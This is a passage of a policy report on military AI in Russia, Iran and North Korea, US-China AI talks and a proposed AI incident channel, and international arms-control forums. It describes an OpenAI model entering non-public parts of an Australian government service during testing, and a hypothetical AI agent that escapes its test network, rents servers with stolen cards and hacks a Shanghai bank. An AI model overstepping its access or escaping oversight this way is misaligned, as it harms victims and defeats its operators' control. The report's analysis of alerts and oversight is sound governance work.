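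Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. This is weaker evidence of autonomy, because V2Us still had modems then and an operator could have intervened. Bondar suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

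On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian investigators said the drone had a camera but no antenna, and flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Its Jetson computer was unencrypted, so they could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and the code that showed which kinds of target it could recognise. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and the software then chooses what to hit there, perhaps a propane tank. "Fully autonomous" is therefore slightly misleading, because a person had already chosen a civilian site.

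The evidence also comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the Jetson computers in two other drones, but the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first of their kind, although Bondar had written in April that V2Us had already caused civilian casualties. Ukraine is also testing AI systems that select their own targets in Crimea.

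Captured hardware can also expose exaggerated claims. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI assistance for its large Orion drone, as well as an aircraft that would command a swarm of ten smaller ones. Ukrainian specialists found that recovered Orions lacked the advanced computers that onboard AI usually needs, and Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used the swarm in combat. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

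Outsiders know less about AI in Russian headquarters than in Russian weapons, because command software leaves no wreckage for them to examine. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russia has shifted from building one comprehensive command system to building smaller programs for particular tasks.

### Western parts, new routes and higher prices

Ukraine's military intelligence agency keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. Bondar found 705 drone parts in the database that could support AI. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total.

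These figures show how much Russia depends on Western electronics, but not how much AI it uses. Bondar included every processor that could theoretically run AI, and where a company is based doesn't show who sold its part to Russia. Jackson's commentary *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (2026) counted only nine Nvidia entries among the database's 6,377 component records. Even finding an Nvidia Jetson in a weapon doesn't prove that the weapon uses AI. When Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found one in a new Russian cruise missile, it wrote only that this "may indicate" AI (*War&Sanctions*, 2026). The agency also used the discovery to argue for stronger sanctions.

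Jackson notes that Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, but Ruberry (2026) points out in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Russian buyers can get Nvidia's Jetson computers through resale markets. Western countries' direct exports of chips and microelectronics to Russia fell sharply after the invasion of Ukraine, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. According to reports cited by Bondar, India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology by 2024. These shipments included about $300 million of advanced servers with Nvidia chips, and drug companies handled some of the trade.

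Bloomberg reported the server sales in 2024 and counted 1,111 machines. Each can hold eight AI processors, so if all the servers were full and reached Russia, they contained almost 8,900 processors, more than four times as many as the cluster that could have trained DeepSeek's V3 in two months. A lack of chips is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Russia has no comparable model.

Sanctions raise prices. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9 percent for other buyers. The estimate covers many goods besides chips. If both groups started from the same price, Russians would have been paying about 72 percent more than others by 2024. That would add about $215 to the price of a $300 drone computer, which an army can afford if the computer makes the drone much harder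 to jam. The same markup would add about $215 million to a $300 million server order.

Russia's AI strategy aims to raise national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, by 2030. This is a modest target, which about 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could meet in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. The servers from India alone could have exceeded it several times over, so the strategy must either use a more demanding measure or leave out much of Russia's computing power. Outsiders who relied on the official figure could badly underestimate Russia's capacity.

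### Iran's claims and the 2026 war

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iranian commanders and state media had advertised AI in drones, missiles and crewless boats. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a study by the American security company Recorded Future, found no independent confirmation that Iran had used AI on the battlefield. Between the start of the war and 1 June, nobody publicly reported finding AI components in a downed Iranian drone. In its wartime announcements about its missiles, Iran emphasised hypersonic weapons and large salvos rather than AI.

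Iran may have used AI that left no recognisable trace, or its enemies may have kept their findings secret. But Iran's most effective methods (waves of missiles and cheap drones, and attacks on shipping) predated its interest in AI. American officials were more open about their own use of AI. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that they said the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and helps choose targets and weapons, had played a part in the air campaign.

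The evidence about Iranian hackers is much better, partly because they used American models and the companies could see their requests. Google reported in February 2026 that a group known as APT42 had used its Gemini models to write and debug malicious tools, and to invent a persona that a particular victim would trust. In malware from another Iranian group, the security company Group-IB found emojis in messages meant for programmers, which are common in AI-written code but rare in code written by people. Recorded Future concludes that AI made Iranian hackers faster without giving them fundamentally new abilities. If they move to open-weight models on their own computers, American companies will no longer see their requests.

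AI probably helped Iran most with propaganda. The makers of a series of anti-American videos with Lego-like figures said they could produce two minutes of film in about a day. They claim to be independent, but told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer.

### North Korea's drones and false job applicants

Almost everything outsiders know about AI in North Korean weapons comes from North Korean state media. *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones* (Sobhan, 2025) cites a state media report from March 2025 that Kim had watched tests of attack drones with AI. The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* describes a later test of drones modelled on the Lancet and the Israeli Harop, at which Kim called for rapid work on AI. Footage showed the drones hitting mock-ups of American armoured vehicles, but this does not prove that they used AI, because a human pilot can guide a drone to such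 a target.

In October 2026 Kim visited North Korea's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones and demanded "absolute superiority" in the technology. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) says he also called for more use of military AI. Reddy's *Kim Jong Un calls for ‘absolute superiority’ in drones* (2026) reports that the exhibits included both old and new models. Independent journalists could not attend, and ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026) warns that nobody could verify the official photographs. Unless outsiders can examine a captured drone, they cannot tell what "AI" means here, which could be anything from steadier flight to choosing a target.

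North Korea's use of AI in cyber operations is easier to confirm. The Korea Daily reports that North Korean hackers have used invented identities to get into foreign technology companies, and AI-enhanced malware to steal cryptocurrency and defence secrets. In August 2025 Anthropic said that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to invent work histories, pass interviews and do the jobs they were hired for. Their wages helped to fund the North Korean government, so they were using an American model to get around US sanctions.

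### Help from China and from each other

In 2022 Iran began supplying Russia with Shahed attack drones and the knowledge to make them. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia has kept improving its own version, the Geran. In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer module and a thermal camera in one variant, which could identify targets and steer towards them without satellite navigation.

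Some of this technology may have returned to Iran. Bondar mentions reports that Iran used a Russian-made Geran-2 against the United Arab Emirates in 2026. Recorded Future says the photographs behind this claim are unconfirmed, but cites a Wall Street Journal report that Russia had supplied parts to improve the drones' navigation and targeting. Neither source shows that Iran received a drone with AI. North Korean troops have probably learned about drone warfare by fighting for Russia.

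China matters to Russia mainly as a route for obtaining chips. Russian and Chinese officials said in February 2024 that they had discussed doctrine for military AI, but outsiders don't know what resulted from the talks. China has repeatedly called for limits on fully autonomous weapons, whereas Russia wants few limits. An Australian news report suggested that Iran may have used satellite images in which a Chinese company, MizarVision, had used AI to identify military sites.

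Neither Washington nor Brussels has announced a channel with any of the three states for discussing military AI or reporting AI accidents. North Korea has stayed out of talks with the United States since 2019. The Shenzhen summit in November 2026 was planned as the first joint meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin. Before it, Trump said he wanted to discuss nuclear weapons and Ukraine (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). If a Russian drone without a radio link strayed into Poland and attacked something, the two sides could still use ordinary military and diplomatic contacts, but they have no agreed way to show that its software had failed.

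### What isolation has and hasn't achieved

Isolation has probably slowed large AI projects most. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* says Russia is behind in supercomputers and language models, but that military uses depend less on huge computing power. Bondar blames the lag on the departure of skilled workers and foreign companies as well as the shortage of chips. China had far more engineers, money and large technology companies when the American chip controls began, so Russia's weakness doesn't show that harsher sanctions would hold China back as much.

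Sanctions have done much less to stop small, specialised systems. A Jetson costs a few hundred dollars, and YOLOv5 is free. Chinese companies' open weights also let Russia use strong language models that it would have struggled to train. The three governments may therefore fall further behind in building advanced AI while their armies and hackers get better at using it.

Outsiders have lost several sources of information. Many foreign technology companies have left Russia. Iran cut off most internet access for 88 days from January 2026, which left large gaps in what researchers could observe. The UN panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea closed in April 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal. Developers in all three countries also depend less on foreign customers than China's do, so they have less reason to release models that a laboratory like CAISI would want to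 test.

Even so, outsiders know more about how Russian weapons use AI than about how the PLA's do, because of the war in Ukraine rather than sanctions. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody has a comparable collection of captured Chinese drones. Wreckage also shows only the weapons that an army has already used. Ukraine said that by the time of the Zaporizhzhia attack, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May.

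## Talks between Washington and Beijing and the AI incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in 2024, and Trump and Xi discussed the subject three times between May and November 2026. The two governments have agreed to set up an incident channel but have not published any rules for using it.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science ministry, the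 internet regulator and other agencies.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to the meeting to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The Americans also complained about misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global rules, a role Washington did not endorse. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a common project.

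Singer's explanation is convincing, but better-matched delegations might not have achieved much more. The Chinese wanted chips, which the Americans would not trade for promises about safety, and an American election was six months away. That August, the two governments agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office before it took place. Trump's officials at first showed little interest in reviving the talks and dealt with China mainly over chips.

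Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. Both governments stated the commitment in almost the same words in their accounts of the meeting. Washington gave up little by agreeing, because Biden had approved a similar rule for American forces the month before.

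The Lima statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It does not restrict AI that looks for incoming missiles or recommends a response, even though a president with a few minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation. Neither side can check that the other is keeping the promise.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which the White House had not yet formally announced. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary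 Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of scholars at Stanford University, includes the view that this start on building institutions was one of the summit's less noticed achievements.

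By early September the two governments were preparing talks on AI safety, with Bessent leading for the United States. The Chinese-language site 华侨网 relayed a Reuters report that these would be the first formal talks specifically about AI in Trump's second term. When reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm this, it said only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" was very important for the two leading AI powers. An alert after an accident would reveal something about failures, but not what either country's systems can do. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) describes the participants as economic officials,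 and they also discussed tariffs at the meetings. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, and Xinhua gave no details of what the two men said about AI.

Public alarm about AI had grown that month after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about superintelligence. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed such fears as a conspiracy to help China, and Chinese state-backed media as scaremongering to help the United States. Both governments softened their language before Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September.

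The leaders held their main talks the next day. Their governments then published separate texts, which agree on the essentials.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
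| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing kept calling it AI. Four days after the summit, Trump made the new term official in the United States by executive order, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The two names probably cover the same systems, but the officials who write the channel's rules will need a definition that doesn't depend on either.

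The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government has explained whether the memorandum or the AI channel would cover a malfunctioning military drone.

### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

Chinese officials said little about the dialogue after the summit. On 28 September Guo told reporters that China was willing to continue it and again stressed the role of the United Nations, Xinhua reported. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to the financial news site Wallstreetcn, the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department.

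Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. They now have more to compare than they did in Geneva. Singer notes that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thought the results of Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks resembled his company's. Singer suggests that the two sides discuss how to organise teams that attack a model to find its faults, but withhold any specialist knowledge that could increase biological risks and the prompts that extract sensitive data.

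On 16 November, Washington announced its new rule on remote access to chips. Yicai reported that Mao criticised "closed and exclusive" groupings that day when a reporter asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. The leaders' next meeting still went ahead in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the second would let a general order an offensive and leave every later choice to software.

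The Chinese account contains neither version. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) republished Xinhua's report of the meeting, in which Xi said that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control. Xinhua presented this as a call by Xi rather than an agreement, and did not mention military decisions. In the report, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence and Trump of "super intelligence".

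Bessent may have accurately described something that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have read too much into a general remark. Until the two governments issue a joint text, as they nearly did after Lima, his interview is weak evidence that China has accepted any limit on conventional weapons. Even the broad version would be hard to enforce, because nobody outside the PLA could tell whether an officer had considered a target or merely pressed a button.

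It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Both governments had called it the "next" one, so they apparently counted the New York talks as the first. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the South Korean news agency Yonhap took the phrase to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange happened on 19 November, but it lasted only a few minutes, in a conversation that also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan. If the governments meant a separate session of specialists, neither appears to have announced one by early December. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no date for such a session.

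Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. Neither government appears to have published an AI agenda for Miami. The two leaders could use the meeting to name the officials responsible for the channel or to publish a joint sentence on military decisions, but the trade deadline will probably take most of their time. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations, which might include AI.

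### What unofficial talks have passed on

Academics, former officials and company researchers have discussed these problems for longer than the governments have, in unofficial meetings that diplomats call Track 2. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI and security in 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it in its early years.

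Participants worked through hypothetical crises and found that they used the same words differently, so they compiled a glossary of AI terms in both languages. In a later joint paper, Melanie Sisson, Colin Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian proposed that the two governments write a common classification of AI failures and incidents and agree on procedures for telling each other about unintended effects of military AI, both of which the official channel still lacks.

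The effect of this advice on governments is harder to establish. Before the Lima statement, the group had discussed keeping AI away from nuclear command systems, but American and Chinese officials had their own reasons for wanting that. Kahl was the Pentagon's senior policy official until 2023, so the group didn't need a formal route to reach people in government. Chinese participants usually have official approval to attend, which limits how freely they can speak but makes it more likely that somebody in Beijing reads their notes.

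Companies and scientists have also held their own talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of the US and Chinese governments. At a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers jointly proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. These researchers can agree on what would be dangerous, but they can't promise that a government will report it.

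Brookings has continued to work on the subject since the official channel was announced. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion Brookings held in October. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

### Earlier hotlines

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, mentions comparisons between the new channel and the "red telephone" of the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach American leaders in readable form. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline the next year. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave translators time to work and left less room for misunderstanding than speech.

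In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. They could check the message by watching where the planes went.

A less famous agreement, from 1971, is closer to what Bessent proposed. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. The trigger was fairly clear because officers can recognise a nuclear weapon and usually know when one is missing.

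The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a much more common problem. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing and sometimes hitting each other. The two navies agreed not to aim guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks, adopted signals to announce their manoeuvres, and met every year to review complaints. These meetings continued when political relations were bad, partly because naval officers ran them and kept them out of the news. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, but the agreement gave officers a routine for sorting out accidents. The AI channel has no comparable rules of conduct or annual review.

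American experience with China is less encouraging. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats tried for hours to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. Beijing later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

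In 2001 Chinese officials probably could not speak until their leaders had settled on a position, and in 2023 China chose to stay silent. Better equipment would not have solved either problem, nor would it have changed the view of some Chinese strategists that reliable crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China, because the Americans expect to be able to talk their way out of trouble.

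Unlike Austin's request for a conversation, an AI alert may not need an answer. It could contain the internet addresses of the servers that an escaped agent is using, and the recipient can block those addresses without replying or admitting that it has read the message.

### How an alert would work

Bessent has said that either government should quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models, but nobody has defined "serious". In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

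Whether an event should be reported through the channel depends on how an incident is defined. In June 2026, during OpenAI's training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. The event was probably too minor to report under a definition based on damage, but it would clearly qualify under one that covers models getting out of their operators' control and into a foreign government's system. If the system had been Chinese, Beijing might have cared more about who was behind the intrusion than about what the model had read.

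The phrase "its own models" causes difficulties too. If a criminal in a third country misuses a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing may not know about it. A sensible rule would probably make each government responsible for incidents at laboratories on its territory, and ask it only to help with incidents involving downloaded copies.

Neither government has named the office that would send messages through the incident channel. Bessent has led the American side, but the Treasury has no staff who monitor AI laboratories. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva, a vice premier responsible for the economy led it in New York, and Mao would not say which department was in charge in October. The United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem in 1987 by agreeing to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, where duty officers exchange standard messages around the clock. In 2013, Washington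 and Moscow agreed to use the same link for serious cyber incidents.

Washington and Beijing have not published a format for AI incident alerts. The convention on nuclear accidents that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster offers a model. It requires a country to report the time, place and nature of an accident, its likely cause, and what is known about the radioactive release. An AI alert could state when the operators lost control, which systems the agent was trying to reach, which servers and accounts it was using, and how to stop it. It would not need to include the model's weights or details of its training. Even so, any warning reveals something about the country's AI capabilities, so officials will be tempted to wait until they are sure they must report.

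The recipient can check a message by comparing the listed servers and times with its own records. If they match, the sender knows about the intrusion, but so would an attacker. Logs from the laboratory would be better evidence, but they are easy to edit, and the two sides have not said whether they would share any.

The governments haven't said whether the recipient of an alert must reply, hold back from retaliation while it investigates, or keep the alert secret. Nor have they said whether the sender must shut the agent down, pay for the damage or warn other countries. The 1971 agreement required the owner of a lost weapon to make it harmless. A similar duty for AI would be useful, but the owner of an escaped agent may be unable to carry it out alone if the agent is running on servers abroad.

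### An escaped agent and a bank in Shanghai

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that finds flaws in software, and the agent escapes the test network. It rents servers in Germany with stolen card details, then hacks into a bank in Shanghai to pay for more servers.

| Hours after the escape | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | The bank notices the intrusion and tells Chinese regulators |
| 9 | The company discovers that the agent has escaped |
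| 14 | The company confirms the connection with the bank and calls an official in Washington |
| 20 | Washington sends an alert to Beijing |

Chinese officials have known about the attack for 15 hours by the time the alert arrives, and they may already have decided that American intelligence is responsible. Almost all of the delay comes before anyone uses the channel, so a faster connection between the two capitals would save little time. American law might not help much either. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, and the report goes to the state's emergency office. The channel would work much better if Washington required laboratories to call a federal duty officer within an hour or two.

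The alert lists the German servers, the stolen accounts and a flaw in the bank's software that the agent has been using. The bank finds the same servers in its records, repairs the flaw and locks the agent out. The alert doesn't prove that the escape was an accident, but it is better evidence than a denial. An innocent government loses little by helping the bank, whereas an attacker would have to give up the access it had worked to obtain.

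Some invented figures show how much an alert could change Beijing's view. Suppose Chinese analysts initially see a 30 percent chance that the intrusion is an accident. They believe Washington would send a usable alert within a day in 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of deliberate attacks. Out of 1,000 intrusions, 300 would be accidents, 180 of them followed by an alert, and 700 would be attacks, 35 of them followed by an alert. An alert would therefore raise the analysts' estimate that the intrusion was an accident to 180 in 215, or 84 percent. A simple denial would leave it at 30 percent, because Washington would deny an attack in either case.

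If no alert arrived, Beijing would be more suspicious than if the channel did not exist, because on the same figures the chance of an accident falls to 120 in 785, or about 15 percent. Yet the company might not have noticed that its agent was gone. The two governments could reduce the risk of misplaced suspicion by agreeing that the victim may also use the channel to ask questions. Beijing could then send the server addresses to Washington at hour 5, and American officials could start calling laboratories before the company discovered the problem.

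The servers would still be running in Germany. Washington could ask the German authorities or the hosting company to shut them down, but the channel doesn't give Washington or Beijing a way to warn Berlin. If the agent had copied itself to other servers, the Americans might have to send several corrections, and each would make the first message look less reliable. Beijing would also have to decide what to tell the public. If it announced that an American AI had robbed a Chinese bank, American officials might hesitate to report the next accident, but if it kept quiet, other banks with the same flaw might not fix it in time.

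If the escape happened at a Chinese laboratory instead, the laboratory might have to tell its regulators within hours, so officials in Beijing could learn of it sooner than American officials would learn of an escape in the United States. They would then need permission to tell a foreign government. An alert that had to wait for a decision by the top leadership could easily arrive too late, as the calls of 2001 suggest. The two governments could test this by rehearsing an invented incident with a bank that has agreed to take part. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour to make sure it worked.

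## International rules that ask for openness about military AI

Several international agreements and UN talks deal with military AI, but none requires a state to show outsiders how its systems work. At most, governments promise to publish their policies or exchange methods voluntarily, and the United States, China and Russia have each refused to promise even that at some point.

### The Political Declaration and the three summits

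The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The declaration is not a treaty, but governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, test AI for clearly defined uses and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

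The Declaration's promises of openness are weak. Under it, armed forces should build AI so that their own defence staff can inspect the methods, data and documentation, but this gives outsiders no information. Governments should also release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the Declaration, but each decides for itself what is appropriate. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration, including the EU's members but not China or Russia.

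The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to attract a wider group.

| Summit and document | Endorsing states | United States | China | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023: Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Most |
| Seoul, September 2024: Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No | Most |
| A Coruña, February 2026: Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No | Some, including France, Germany and the Netherlands |

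In The Hague, governments invited each other to write national strategies for military AI and share good practice. In A Coruña, they encouraged states to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allows. Most of the governments present in A Coruña did not endorse this request, even though it was modest and made a large exception for national security.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

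The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on elements for a possible future agreement. The members had already provisionally settled much of the text in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025. The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters. The chair explained at the September session, according to a United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a system can do, not what its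 makers designed it to do.

This description is much broader than China's 2022 category of unacceptable weapons, which left out any weapon an operator could switch off. The Russian drone used in the Zaporizhzhia attack would probably fit the description, if the Ukrainian investigators are right about how it chose its target. But the experts did not ban all the weapons they described, so China and Russia could accept the text without giving any up.

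The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that delegates discussed the result a week later at a preparatory meeting. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. France listed what was missing, including technical details of testing and reviews of weapons that a state modifies after approving them. The December draft had recommended reviewing significant modifications. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), Belgium had warned before the final session against a "consensus spree" of deletions.

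The full CCW membership then met in Geneva in November for its review conference. Russia delayed the opening with a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the 128 parties from starting treaty negotiations.

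Instead, the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument, but it doesn't commit any state to disclose anything before 2029.

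### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, so the big military powers can't block them, but they don't bind states. The table gives votes from either the full Assembly or its First Committee, where all members first vote on disarmament.

| Subject and year | Stage | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 |
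| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI, 2024 | Full Assembly | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Military AI, 2025 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | First Committee | 115 | 8 | 44 |

In 2023 Russia and India voted against the UN First Committee's draft resolution on autonomous weapons and China abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Support was almost the same in the 2026 committee vote, which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported under the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

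The resolutions won large majorities partly because they demand so little. The 2025 text on autonomous weapons, in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), encourages states to hold further exchanges and calls on the CCW's members to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". It doesn't call on any government to publish a policy or report an accident. The 2025 resolution on military AI led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026.

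The United States supported the military AI resolution in 2024 but opposed it in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. It said the text risked "creating a global governance regime" over a critical technology and American forces (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command divided the EU, with France voting against it alongside the United States, Russia and Britain. The American vote came a year after Biden and Xi made their own commitment on the subject in Lima.

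### What each kind of openness would show

**Publishing national policies.** A useful policy specifies which officials must approve an autonomous weapon, when they must do so, and what the exceptions are. Outsiders could then ask whether a particular drone went through the process. The Pentagon has published its directive on autonomous weapons, and Britain published detailed rules on military AI in November 2024. A government can comply on paper by promising "human control" without specifying what an operator must do, and China's position papers on military AI come close to this. None of these forums keeps a public register of national policies, so there is no reliable count of how many states have published theirs.

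**Sharing methods of weapons review**

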